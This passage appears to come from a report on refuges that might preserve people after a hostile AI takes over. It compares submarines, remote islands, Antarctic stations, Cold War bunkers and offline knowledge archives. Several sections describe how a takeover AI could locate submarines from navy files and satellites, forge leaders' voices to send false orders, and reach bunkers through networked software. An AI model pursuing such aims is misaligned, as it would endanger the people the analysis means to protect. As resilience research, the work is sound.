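Military analysts debate whether missile submarines can stay hidden because the submarines deter a nuclear attack only if an enemy can't destroy them all first. Their evidence comes from navies hunting each other's submarines, which is closer to an AI's search for refuges than anything in the research on pandemics or nuclear winter.

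Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, argued in 2025 that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies in the last century. Satellites can look for the faint ripples a submarine makes on the surface. Quantum magnetic sensors could, in theory, detect a steel hull from tens of kilometres away, and ordinary internet cables on the seabed could pick up pressure waves from a passing submarine. AI would combine signals that are too weak to reveal a submarine on their own.

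China is trying to build such a system. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a plan with five layers: seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI that merges the data. Much of it is still at the research or prototype stage, and Horowitz thinks complete transparency is unlikely, partly because sending data under water is difficult. Erickson (2026) agrees that American advantages under water are eroding, but finds China's ability to detect submarines much more limited beyond the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

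DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) describes a Chinese study in which an AI system located a submarine about 95 per cent of the time in computer simulations. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, an analysis from a British defence institute, points out that the simulations assumed many linked layers of sensors. A navy could perhaps install these in a strait or near its own coast, but hardly across an ocean.

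Others expect submarines to stay hidden. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, including quantum sensors and satellites, only AI applied to passive sonar (listening without sending out sound) improves detection, and only gradually. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, also expects missile submarines to remain survivable for at least 20 years. Better software can't fully make up for quieter submarines, because a more sensitive detector also gives more false alarms. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied, which may also help submarines stay hidden.

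Those who doubt that new sensors will make submarines easy to find have the better case for the open ocean over the next few years. Stupples relies heavily on what sensors might do in theory, and China's best result comes from a simulation. Forecasts that submarines will stay hidden for several decades are less convincing, because AI could greatly speed up sensor development.

### Submarines after a takeover

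Stefanick's argument also depends on the enormous military spending needed to hunt American missile submarines, and on navies' ability to jam sensors or use decoys. An AI that had already taken over might have no navy left to oppose it and far more factories than any government has now.

The oceans cover about 361 million square kilometres. Navies keep real detection ranges secret, but the number of sensors needed to cover that area depends on the square of the range:

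- With a range of 5 kilometres, 361 million ÷ (π × 5²) ≈ 4.6 million sensors.
- With a range of 1 kilometre, 361 million ÷ (π × 1²) ≈ 115 million sensors.

An AI with only today's factories would struggle to make and place even the smaller number during a 90-day patrol. An AI whose industry doubled every year might manage it within several years. A submarine would therefore be safest in the first months, when its crew still had food.

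The AI might find submarines without searching the whole ocean, because a navy's files contain patrol areas, repair schedules and recordings of how each boat sounds. Missile submarine crews also listen for orders, so an AI that had the right codes could order a boat home. Or it could wait, since every crew has to come up eventually, and Stefanick writes that navies must assume satellites can see any submarine in port or on the surface.

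Nuclear weapons make a submarine a worse refuge, because even an AI that ignored fishing villages would have good reason to hunt a boat carrying missiles. A retired submarine refitted without missiles would avoid this problem, but an old boat may be noisier and easier to find.

### How researchers rank islands

Turchin and Green looked for islands thousands of kilometres from large settlements and away from shipping routes. An ideal island would already have 100 to 1,000 inhabitants, along with fertile land, fresh water, a source of energy, a harbour and a mountain at least a kilometre high in case of tsunamis. They chose 15 of about a million islands to compare, but did not give them numerical scores.

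One of the favoured refuges is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. Its only residents are about 45 people at a scientific station. It has no airport, and a return trip by ship from Réunion takes 28 days. The main island has fresh water, edible plants and some 3,000 sheep, but no large trees, so survivors who wanted to resettle the mainland might have nothing to build a ship from.

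Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, rank whole countries instead. Their 2020 paper, *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, compared 20 island states, each with more than 250,000 people and no land border, in nine areas that affect resilience. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* later combined 14 international indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58.

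Boyd and Wilson then considered disasters that block sunlight, such as a nuclear war that fills the upper atmosphere with soot. They reduced each island state's food production by the crop losses that climate models predict, and kept the states that could still provide 2,200 kilocalories per person a day. In the worst case, only five of 38 could: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. A comparison of 13 factors, including energy, manufacturing and political stability, again put Australia first and New Zealand second.

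A hostile AI could search for people on remote islands, unlike a virus or a cloud of soot. New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 influenza because they enforced strict quarantines, but software can reach an island through a cable or a satellite link. Boyd and Wilson's 13 factors include communication, which they measure by the share of people who use the internet. High internet use is a reasonable sign of resilience in a famine, but it could be a weakness if a hostile AI controlled the networks.

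Distance also protects a refuge less when something is searching for it. According to Turchin and Green, the Allies sent cruisers to Kerguelen during the Second World War to check whether Germans were hiding there. An AI could check by satellite instead.

The rankings are more relevant if the AI breaks down or people shut it down, or if the threat is an engineered disease that spreads only through travel.

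### Tristan da Cunha and New Zealand

Tristan da Cunha, a British island in the South Atlantic, has roughly 240 inhabitants and no airstrip. The voyage from Cape Town takes about a week. The islanders fish, grow potatoes and keep sheep and cattle, so they could probably feed themselves for years after the last ship, but they would run out of diesel, medicines and engine parts. When the island's volcano erupted in 1961, everyone had to leave for Britain, and most could not return for two years. If it erupted again after a global catastrophe, there might be nobody to evacuate them.

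Other small communities are just as fragile. Pitcairn, in the Pacific, has supported about 50 people for some 200 years, but Turchin and Green note that an earlier population there died out.

Rebuilding from such small numbers would be slow. Turchin and Green estimate that a submarine's crew and their descendants would number at most a few thousand a century after landing, by which time most of their equipment would be gone. Reaching a million people would take nearly 300 years. Tristan's islanders would start with houses, livestock and more practice at farming, but they would be about as short of specialists.

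New Zealand has about five million people, with universities, hospitals and power stations. Turchin and Green think it could maintain roughly mid-20th-century technology on its own. Boyd and Wilson are less optimistic because New Zealand, though it exports far more food than its people eat, imports fuel and machinery. As fuel ran out and irreplaceable parts failed, farms might be unable to harvest, refrigerate or transport food, and the country could return to 18th-century agriculture. They accept that earlier work, including their own, may have paid too little attention to trade.

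*No Place to Hide?* also finds that New Zealand has only a small industrial base. The country does make its own nitrogen fertiliser, and the phosphorus already in its soil could last for years or even decades. Stocks of fuel and spare parts would therefore probably help its recovery more than extra food.

Tristan da Cunha could save lives, but even a partial recovery from there would probably take centuries. New Zealand might partly recover within a few decades if it kept its machinery running, but an AI could not overlook it. The country's banks, telephones and power grid also depend on networks, so a loss of control could begin there on the same day as everywhere else.

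### Antarctic stations

About 1,000 people spend the winter in Antarctica. Roughly 40 of them are at the American South Pole station, where aircraft normally can't land for about eight months. A station like this has to store enough fuel and food for the whole winter, and usually keeps more in case a delivery fails. The crew, which includes mechanics, electricians and a doctor, is used to repairing things without outside help.

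Fuel is the main problem. Suppose 40 people live in a station that uses 500 kilowatts of electricity from diesel generators. In a year they would need about

- 25 tonnes of food, at 1.7 kilograms per person a day;
- 900 tonnes of diesel, or more than a million litres.

If a polar station's crew shut most of the buildings and cut their power use to 100 kilowatts, a year's diesel would last five years, but they would run short of food. Growing all of it under lamps would take about 400 kilowatts, which would use up most of the fuel they had saved. People at coastal stations could fish and hunt seals and penguins, as stranded explorers did a century ago, but there is nothing to hunt at the South Pole.

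No Antarctic station could support a lasting community. The continent has almost no soil and no trees, and no children are growing up there to replace the crew. Survivors would have to leave by ship or aircraft, which normally come from outside Antarctica. The stations would also be easy to find, since governments publish their positions and a heated building stands out against the ice.

Still, a winter crew would be isolated from an epidemic or a short period of violence elsewhere. If ships or aircraft could reach the crew afterwards, its members could bring useful technical skills to survivors in other places.

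### Peoples who live with little outside contact

Beckstead cites an estimate by the campaign group Survival International that more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples prefer to be left alone. They know how to live without electricity or imported goods, and they live in many separate places. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, who probably number fewer than 100, apparently survived the 2004 tsunami unharmed. Turchin and Green suggest that their lives might continue unchanged if everyone else disappeared.

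Isolated peoples such as the Sentinelese might be among the most likely to survive a loss of control over AI, because they don't rely on networks and would pose little danger to it. But a group as small as the Sentinelese might die out within a few generations for unrelated reasons.

Calling uncontacted peoples humanity's backup raises ethical problems. They have not agreed to the role, and nobody could ask them without making the contact they have refused. Contact could kill them, since many have no resistance to common diseases. Delivering seeds, tools or books would therefore endanger the people it was meant to help.

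It would also be wrong to keep people poor so that they stay useful. Turchin and Green worry that northern peoples who come to depend on rifles and motor boats will lose older survival skills, and want to preserve those skills. A community can choose to teach its children to hunt with traditional tools. Outsiders can pay for that teaching if the community wants it, but they have no right to discourage anyone from buying a motor boat.

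Governments should protect these peoples' land and leave them alone whatever the risk from AI. If they survived a catastrophe, they would have no duty to rebuild an industrial society they never wanted to join.

### The refuges compared

The figures for people and supplies below are approximate, and "ease of finding" assumes an AI with access to satellites and old records.

| Refuge | People | Months without resupply | Ability to rebuild | Ease of finding |
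|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarine on patrol | 155 | 3 | Low: few women, no farming equipment | Very hard in the open ocean, easy in port |
| Refitted submarine | 100–300 | 6, or up to 60 with enough food | Moderate, if it can reach habitable land | Hard while submerged, but older boats may be noisy |
| Kerguelen | 45 | Uncertain; perhaps years with sheep and fishing | Low: too few people, no large trees | Easy |
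| Tristan da Cunha | 240 | Years for food, much less for fuel and medicines | Low for centuries | Easy |
| New Zealand | 5 million | Years for food, perhaps months for fuel | High if machinery keeps working | Impossible to miss |
| South Pole station | 40 | At least 8 | Very low without transport | Easy |
| Peoples with little outside contact | Often fewer than 100 in a group | No resupply needed | Able to continue their own way of life, with no duty to rebuild another | Moderate: some live under forest, but others' locations are known |

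## What Cold War bunkers and civil defence achieved

Governments have built refuges on a large scale once before, to survive a nuclear war. The United States and Britain built bunkers mainly for leaders and officials, while Switzerland and Finland built shelters for most of their people. No nuclear attack came, so nobody knows whether these refuges would have saved their occupants. But decades of running them and rehearsing their use produced evidence about secrecy, staffing and upkeep, which would be problems for any refuge.

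### Bunkers for governments

American planners aimed for "continuity of government", meaning that someone with legal authority could still give orders after an attack. Beckstead reports that the United States spent billions of dollars on a network of bunkers whose full extent is still unknown.

Mount Weather, inside a Virginia mountain 48 miles by air from Washington, had room for the president, the Cabinet, the Supreme Court and many other officials, according to Time's *Civil Defense Doomsday Hideaway*. Raven Rock in Pennsylvania, which Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints* calls an "Underground Pentagon", was even larger, at 265,000 square feet. Congress had a bunker under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. The bunker's last director describes it in PBS's *Interview with Paul Fritz Bugas*. Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado is a working command centre for detecting missiles and aircraft.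 Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Fifty Years of Mission in the Mountain* (2016) gives its history.

Britain's counterpart was a former stone quarry at Corsham, near Bath. Subterranea Britannica's *Struggle for Survival* tells its story from released government files.

The table uses figures from these accounts. It also takes the Greenbrier's cost from the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker*, Mount Weather's number of beds from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and Cheyenne Mountain's supplies from the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Cheyenne Mountain Air Force Station (NORAD), Colorado*.

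| Site | People | Supplies | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenbrier | 1,080 beds | Fuel for 40–45 days | $14 million to build |
| Mount Weather | 2,000 cots | Tanks holding over a month's water for 200 people, plus underground ponds | Tens of millions of dollars on upkeep and improvements by 1991 |
| Cheyenne Mountain | 350–580 at work in 2016 | 30 days | $142 million to build |
| Corsham | 4,000 | 30 days | First estimate £1.2 million, with later overruns |

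The Greenbrier bunker cost about $13,000 a bed at the prices of the time. Most of the bunkers' supplies would have run out in four to six weeks. The Corsham bunker, for example, held 120,000 army ration packs, enough to give 4,000 people one a day for 30 days.

### How the Greenbrier kept its secret and lost it

The Greenbrier's builders hid the bunker beneath a new hotel wing, building both between 1959 and 1962. Bugas recalls that the amount of concrete was the hardest thing to explain. The hotel openly labelled its new exhibition hall a fallout shelter, and rumours about a refuge for the president faded after construction ended.

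Afterwards, 12 to 15 government employees ran the bunker while posing as staff of Forsythe Associates, a company that looked after the hotel's audio and video equipment. They spent 15 to 20 per cent of their time actually doing this work. Time reports that only half a dozen members of Congress knew the bunker existed. There were still clues, such as the remarkable number of bathrooms, most of them for men, mentioned in KUNC's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011).

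In 1992 Ted Gup, a journalist who had already written about Mount Weather, asked to stay in that wing. Guests never asked for it, so the hotel looked into his background. Deseret News' *Hotel executive tried to stop story but government wouldn't help* reports that Gup asked as soon as he arrived whether the hotel had a nuclear fallout shelter. The hotel's president called the idea preposterous. He wanted to tell Gup the secret, hoping Gup would drop the story out of patriotism, but the government refused.

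Gup's article appeared in the Washington Post's Sunday magazine on 31 May 1992, two days after the Washington Times printed a shorter version, so Beckstead's date of 1993 is a year too late. The government closed the bunker in 1995.

Congressional leaders said that exposure had undermined the bunker because it could not withstand a direct hit and so depended on secrecy. It was probably near the end of its life anyway. In Deseret News' *U.S. maintains secret bunker for top officials*, the Post's executive editor points out that it relied on a long warning of an attack, and the House majority leader calls it "a relic of the Cold War".

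Mount Weather depended much less on secrecy. American officials assumed the Soviet Union knew where it was, and they trusted the rock to protect it, but some weapons experts thought a direct hit would destroy it. Peace activists knew about the site at Corsham by 1967, but the British government did not acknowledge it until 2004.

### Shelters for a whole population

A 1963 Swiss law entitles every resident to a place in a shelter. Switzerland has 9 million residents, including foreigners and refugees (Reuters, *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network*, 2024), and roughly 370,000 shelters (Newser, *Switzerland Decides It's Time to Upgrade Civilian Bunkers*). People who build new homes must include a shelter or pay towards a public one.

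The payment is now 1,400 francs per place, according to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Mise en œuvre du concept concernant les ouvrages de protection* (2025). The office bases this on the extra cost of adding a shelter to a building. At that price, places for 9 million people would cost

9 million × 1,400 francs = 12.6 billion francs

The Swiss have spread this cost over six decades and a great many private builders.

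Some of the shelters are more than 40 years old, and their ventilation units and gas filters are wearing out. Revised rules that took effect on 1 January 2026 set lifetimes for these parts and require beds and dry toilets in public shelters that lack them. The federal government will spend about 220 million francs over 15 years from 2027, but only on command posts and civil defence stations. The cantons can draw on about 880 million francs of builders' payments to fund ordinary people's shelters, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal Council wants to modernize ageing shelters due to wars*.

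Finland has a similar system. Its Rescue Act requires the owners of larger new buildings to include a shelter, and the country has about 4.8 million places for 5.6 million people. Many shelters serve as car parks, sports halls or swimming pools in peacetime, and their owners must be able to clear them for use within 72 hours.

Food may be the weakest part of the Swiss system. Beckstead cites a claim that the shelters hold enough for four and a half months. But Swissinfo's *The forgotten underground world of Swiss bunkers* reports that people are responsible for bringing their own food, and that many keep no emergency supplies at home. A family that brought only a bag of groceries would run out and have to leave within days.

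### What went wrong in exercises

The most revealing test took place in 1987 at Lucerne's Sonnenberg shelter, two motorway tunnels that the city could close and fill with 20,000 people. Tunnels and Tunnelling puts the shelter's cost at $32.5 million, about $1,600 a place, and says the motorway project helped pay for it.

Civil defence workers had a week to set up 10,000 bunks in one tunnel, but completed only a quarter of the planned work. Trolleys carrying the beds got stuck in the corridors, and people had to run through the tunnels to pass on messages. SwissCommunity's *Sonnenberg bunker is drawing attention due to the war in Ukraine* reports that the four concrete doors officially passed the test, but that several participants later told a guide at the site that one would not close properly. Swissinfo's *Lucerne says goodbye to the Cold War* reports that the city left these faults unrepaired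 because of the cost and eventually reduced the shelter to 2,000 places.

The problem with leaders' bunkers was getting people there in time. The Greenbrier's staff needed four to eight hours to prepare the bunker for Congress. A helicopter took about 20 minutes to fly from the White House to Mount Weather, but a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. British planners counted on at least seven days' warning, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 moved too fast for Britain to start any of its civil defence measures.

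In 1961 British officials realised that sending senior people to Corsham during a crisis would remove them just when they were trying to prevent a war. They decided to keep the government in London throughout the warning period, which made it more likely that ministers would leave too late. According to Thin Pinstriped Line's *Planning For the End* (2021), the plan by the mid-1960s was to split the government into separate groups and keep Corsham as a decoy and reserve.

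People were also reluctant to leave their families. Tip O'Neill, a former Speaker of the House, recalled that he "kind of lost interest" in the Greenbrier on learning that his wife couldn't come, according to the Nuclear Museum. Bugas says that later plans made room for 1,400 relatives. There is some evidence that staff would come without their families. When a power cut blacked out much of the north-eastern United States in November 1965, Mount Weather's director feared a nuclear strike and called in the 200 or so employees who lived nearby. More than 80 per cent came, although their families had no place in the bunker. But they had only a short journey and no bombs had fallen, so this was a fairly easy test of whether staff would leave their families in an attack.

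Governments found it hard to stay interested in plans they never used. In 1958 a British working party decided that civil defence needed 250,000 maps. Officials put off buying them that year, and again in 1963 and 1965, and then forgot about them. The Corsham bunker was ready by August 1962, but it depended on regional headquarters to carry out its orders, and for years those headquarters existed mostly as plans. Even Switzerland's parliament voted in 2011 to drop the country's shelter requirement, and reversed its decision only after the Fukushima nuclear disaster two days later. Swiss civil defence is now short of people. Swissinfo reports that it had 57,000 members at the start of 2025, against a target of 72,000, and might have only 50,000 by 2030.

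### What planners stored for the recovery

Some preparations were for the period after people left the shelters. Mount Weather's staff kept track, day and night, of everyone in line to succeed the president. American agencies divided their senior officials into three teams, so that one could stay at headquarters while the others went to separate sites. In Britain, a minister in each region would have taken over all the powers of government if the regions lost contact with Corsham.

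The US Federal Reserve kept a wall of banknotes nine feet high in a bunker at Culpeper, Virginia, to restart the economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City had an office in a salt mine 650 feet underground. According to Zuckerman, an employee went there twice a year to practise sending the messages that would restore banking services. Standard Oil of New Jersey stored its vital records at another underground site and updated them monthly. Switzerland keeps a microfilm archive at Heimiswil, in conditions that should preserve it for 500 years, according to the Swiss National Museum's *Shelters a Swiss phenomenon* (2022).

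Nearly all of this would have helped to restart institutions rather than industry. Banknotes are useful only if there is something to buy, and company records only if the company still has staff and equipment. In a 1966 exercise, British planners imagined the aftermath of an attack near Bristol. Three weeks after the bombs fell, the survivors had flour, but bakeries had no fuel or water. Petrol sat in underground tanks because there was no electricity to pump it out. The regional commissioner tried to make people pay for food and had to give up. If the planners were right, generators and hand pumps would have been more useful in those weeks than stored banknotes.

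The bunkers also showed little sign of planning for a long recovery. The Greenbrier's vault held the documents needed to run Congress, and Corsham had 11.3 million sheets of duplicating paper. Officials expected to manage a country that still had farms, workshops and millions of people who knew how to use them. A small group that survived a loss of control of AI might have none of these.

### How an AI differs from a missile

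British planners expected the bombing to last between two and seven days. A month's supplies made sense because the attack would be over and much of the fallout would have decayed before they ran out. An AI could remain dangerous for years, so stocks like Corsham's would be enough only if the AI broke down or people shut it off within weeks.

If the Soviet Union had not found the Greenbrier before a war, the bunker could have run its generators and used its radios with little risk that a missile already in flight would change course. An AI could continue searching for a refuge after the occupants had moved in, and could track them there. The Greenbrier's thirty years of secrecy is therefore weak evidence about whether a refuge could hide from an AI, though it does show that a believable cover business can satisfy the neighbours' curiosity.

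Modern bunkers also depend on networks in ways that older ones did not. Roughton's *Beyond the Blast Doors* describes Cheyenne Mountain as a hub for information from satellites and ground sensors around the world. A contractor works around the clock to keep its software running. The granite blocks electromagnetic pulses but would not stop malicious software that arrived with the data. The staff could disconnect the cables, but the command centre could not then do its job. A refuge from AI should copy older equipment like that at the Greenbrier, where an operator could start the diesel generators by hand in a few minutes.

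Orders would also be harder to trust. For years Mount Weather kept a recorded message from President Eisenhower to reassure the public that the government was still working. An AI could imitate any leader's voice and send false instructions to regional officials waiting for real ones. Couriers and paper codes would help, as long as people agreed on them beforehand and never put the codes on a computer.

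The findings about people and machinery apply to any refuge, whoever the enemy is, because filters still wear out, trolleys still get stuck and officials still want to bring their children. Keeping a refuge always occupied, as Jebari proposed, would avoid the last-minute journey, and letting families live there would remove a reason to stay away. The occupants should rehearse with everything they would use in an emergency, as Lucerne did, and have money set aside to fix what fails.

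In an emergency shutdown of power and networks, Switzerland's trained civil defence workers could be much more valuable than its shelters, because they are already organised locally and could hand out supplies and carry messages.

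## What an offline archive can pass on

Cold War governments stored banknotes, maps and legal records so that they could restart their institutions. People restarting industry would also need to know how to make things. Several organisations keep technical knowledge offline, although none of those described below chose what to store with a loss of control of AI in mind.

### The main archives in 2026

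| Archive | Contents | Medium | Intended life | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic World Archive, Svalbard | Manuscripts, art, institutional records | Photographic film | Centuries | A scanner and a computer |
| GitHub Arctic Code Vault, Svalbard | Software, guides to computing, Wikipedia | 188 reels of the same film | 1,000 years | A magnifier for most of the guides, a scanner and a computer for the software |
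| Memory of Mankind, Austria | Texts and pictures that anyone can submit | Ceramic tablets | 1 million years | A magnifier |
| Manual for Civilization, San Francisco | About 1,000 books | Paper | As long as the paper lasts | Good light |
| Offline Wikipedia | About 7 million articles in English | Drives, laptops, phones | As long as the device works | A working device and electricity |
| Svalbard Global Seed Vault | Over a million seed samples | Frozen seeds | Decades or longer, depending on the crop | Land, water and farmers |

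The first two share a disused coal mine on a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. The BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works* describes how the company Piql turns customers' files into images that look like a mass of tiny QR codes. Most early deposits were cultural, such as manuscripts from the Vatican Library. The Arctic World Archive has since become an independent foundation. Its largest deposit so far, on 28 February 2026, came from more than 25 organisations and included research on food security, according to Arctic World Archive's *Largest deposit on Svalbard*.

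Piql prints instructions on the film that people can read with a magnifier, but they would need a machine to decode the data. Each frame has about eight million pixels. Someone copying one pixel a second for eight hours a day would take about nine months to finish one frame.

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, reported depositing 21 terabytes of it (GitHub, 2020). The later additions would be more useful to survivors. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* (2022) describes a "Tech Tree", a set of works on computers and the technologies behind them, mostly in readable form. The company also added the text of Wikipedia in five languages.

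Memory of Mankind has a much better medium for people without computers. One ceramic tablet, 20 centimetres square, holds the text of five 400-page books, and the project says a tenfold magnifier is enough to read it. Two hundred tablets could hold a thousand practical manuals of that length. But the project's founder, the ceramicist Martin Kunze, did not intend the archive for survivors. Memory of Mankind says a future society should find it only once that society knows about as much as ours does. The tablets lie deep in a salt mine at Hallstatt, where the salt slowly closes around them. The only maps are on ceramic tokens, and to use one, people would need satellite-measured coordinates and the ability to reconstruct ancient coastlines. The project is still collecting texts and has not yet carried out its plan to gather newspaper articles automatically. Putting copies of such tablets in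 village libraries would make more sense for recovery.

The Manual for Civilization is closer to a recovery library, at least in name. Long Now Foundation's *What books would you want to restart civilization from scratch?* reports 1,007 books on the shelves and a target of about 3,500. Only one of the collection's four categories covers practical skills such as growing food, midwifery and forging tools. The others are history and futurism, science fiction, and great works of literature and thought. The foundation uses the idea of restarting civilisation mainly to provoke discussion. It keeps the books in The Interval, its bar and museum in San Francisco, so one fire could destroy them all.

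The non-profit organisation Kiwix compresses Wikipedia into files that people can read offline (Kiwix, 2026). A full copy takes about 119 gigabytes, or about a quarter of that without pictures. GearJunkie reports that Kiwix knows of 12 to 15 million users, so a disaster is unlikely to destroy every copy. However, phones, laptops and drives tend to fail within a decade or two, and the factories that make new ones might have stopped. Survivors would need to print or copy out the most useful pages before their devices fail, or have them on paper already. Ten thousand pages, printed on both sides, weigh about 25 kilograms.

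The seed vault, which Live Science's *'Doomsday' Library Joins Seed Vault in Arctic Norway* dates to 2008, is the only one of the six with a clear record of helping people rebuild something they had lost. During the Syrian civil war, the agricultural research centre ICARDA lost access to its seed bank near Aleppo. From 2015 it withdrew duplicates from Svalbard, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seed back to the vault. ICARDA could do this because it still had plant breeders and working research stations.

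### From limestone to electric power

Nobody could print everything an industrial society knows. Dartnell's solution in *The Knowledge* is to select facts from which people can work out many others, and to teach them how to experiment so that they can fill the gaps. Survivors could also skip stages that took earlier generations centuries, and live off abandoned tools and materials while they learned. Lime and charcoal come early in such a plan because so much else depends on them. One route from there to electricity has five steps:

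1. People stack wood, cover it with earth and let it smoulder with very little air. About five tonnes of dry wood give one tonne of charcoal, which burns hotter than wood and is mostly carbon.
2. They heat limestone to about 900 °C, which drives off carbon dioxide and leaves quicklime (CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂). A hundred kilograms of limestone gives 56 kilograms of quicklime. Builders can make mortar from it, and farmers can spread it on acid soil.
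3. In a furnace with a strong blast of air, burning charcoal produces carbon monoxide, which strips the oxygen from iron ore (Fe₂O₃ + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO₂). Limestone added to the furnace combines with sandy impurities to form a liquid slag, which floats on the molten iron.
4. Workers cast the iron in sand moulds to make the parts of a lathe. To get flat surfaces, they rub three plates together in pairs and scrape off the high spots. Two plates can fit each other if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three fit in every pairing only if all are flat. A crude lathe can then make parts for a more accurate one.
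5. The lathe turns the shaft and bearings of a generator, in which coils of copper wire move through a magnetic field. A stream of half a cubic metre a second, falling three metres, could supply about 9 kilowatts at 60 per cent efficiency (1,000 × 9.8 × 0.5 × 3 × 0.6). That would run a small workshop and the lights in a clinic.

Smelting iron with charcoal takes a lot of woodland. If a tonne of iron needs two tonnes of charcoal, made from ten tonnes of dry wood, and a hectare grows four tonnes of dry wood a year, each tonne of iron uses a year's growth from 2.5 hectares. Survivors near a scrapyard could melt old engine blocks instead, perhaps for decades. The Long Now Foundation lists David Gingery's books as possible material for such archives. He wrote a series on building a home foundry and using it to make a lathe and other machine tools.

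Instructions for all five steps would fit in a short book, but following them is harder. A charcoal burner judges from the smoke when to shut off the air, and a founder judges by touch whether the moulding sand is too wet. Overly wet sand can make molten iron burst out of the mould.

### Skills that people failed to write down

Sociologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, because people learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. The best-known study is Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), about British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser from Canada. No one managed it from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had personal contact with people who had built a working laser, and even that was not always enough.

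Collins later described one important detail, the length of the wire between a capacitor and an electrode. It had to be no longer than about 20 centimetres, which meant mounting a heavy capacitor in an awkward position. Some early builders had kept the wire short without realising that this mattered, so they could not have included the requirement in their instructions.

The United States had a similar problem with Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. Workers in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989. When the government needed more about a decade later, it had few records of the process, and nearly everyone who knew how to make the material had left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that solving the production problems had cost $69 million. A 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explains that a modern purification step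 removed an impurity that the finished material needed. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records of what they believed they were doing would have left it out.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would have to partly reinvent nuclear weapons. They draw on interviews with American weapons designers and the history of other countries' programmes. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and British scientists had helped to design it. The Soviet Union still took four years to build its own and Britain nearly six, compared with about three for the original. These delays can't be attributed entirely to missing skill, because both countries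 also had to build an industry to produce plutonium.

Written knowledge did better in an experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s. Three young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible bomb design from published information in about three years. But they never had to build it, and whenever they proposed a test, Livermore's experts gave them the likely result.

These cases all involve advanced technology with little room for error. Making charcoal or lime leaves more room, and people who know that a process works can keep trying until they succeed. But simple techniques can also be lost. Iron Age miners at Hallstatt cut heart-shaped slabs of salt from the rock. Natural History Museum Vienna's *Mining methods from the Hallstatt Period* reports that modern experimenters, who had the miners' marks on the walls to guide them but no instructions, could not remove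 large slabs of that kind in one piece.

Archivists could reduce the problem by giving every manual to people who had never done the job, forbidding them to ask questions, and rewriting it wherever they failed. That would catch omissions like the length of Collins's wire. It would be less likely to catch an impurity like Fogbank's, because testers today would buy the same raw materials as the writers. Storing samples of those materials with the manual would help later users find differences between their own materials and the originals.

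### Which trades, and how many people

An archive is therefore most useful to people who already practise a trade and need reminding of its rarer tasks. The five steps above require charcoal burners, smelters, founders, blacksmiths, machinists and electricians. The community would also need doctors, midwives, vets, water engineers, seed savers, builders, toolmakers and teachers, among others. A reasonable plan would cover at least twenty trades.

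Suppose each specialist in a community has a 20 per cent chance of dying or leaving within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that the community keeps all its 20 trades depends heavily on how many people know each one.

| People per trade | Specialists | Chance of keeping all 20 trades for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.8²⁰ ≈ 1% |
| 3 | 60 | (1 − 0.2³)²⁰ ≈ 85% |
| 4 | 80 | (1 − 0.2⁴)²⁰ ≈ 97% |

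If three in four adults had to farm, as in many societies before industry, a community would need 240 adults to support 60 specialists, or perhaps 400 people including children. Jebari's refuge for 150 would be too small unless its members each learned two or three trades. Cross-training reduces the number of people needed, but each death then removes a specialist from more than one trade. The table's estimates are also too optimistic if one epidemic could kill all three of a community's machinists.

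The specialists must then train their own replacements. If each works for 30 years, a group of 60 needs two new specialists a year. If training takes five years, the group must always have about ten apprentices and enough real work to train them on.

Regular work is also the best way to maintain skills before a catastrophe. Carpenters in Japan traditionally rebuild the Ise shrine every 20 years, so that people who learned on one rebuilding can teach on the next. At Guédelon in France, craftspeople have been building a castle with medieval methods since 1997, with tourists paying part of the cost. Some of the carpenters later helped restore the roof of Notre-Dame. Britain let too much time pass between designing one class of nuclear submarine and the next, and had to bring in American engineers to help with the Astute class.

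Governments could pay for similar workshops in ordinary towns. This would be cheaper than training people inside a refuge, and more trained people would be left alive after a disaster that most people survived. At least once a year, the trainees should work without phones or online manuals, using any machines they expect to rely on after a disaster.

### What the collapse-and-recovery model measures

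*Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, which treats archives as "recovery kits", tries to estimate how much preparation could help. It models ten imagined societies over 1,000 years. Each uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for a number of years (the **recovery delay**) and restarts with only part of its original stock (the **recovery fraction**).

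One of the scenarios, which *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* calls Ouroboros, begins with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year. Ignoring the small random variations in the model, it would

- collapse after 800 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 615 years;
- lie dormant for 70 years;
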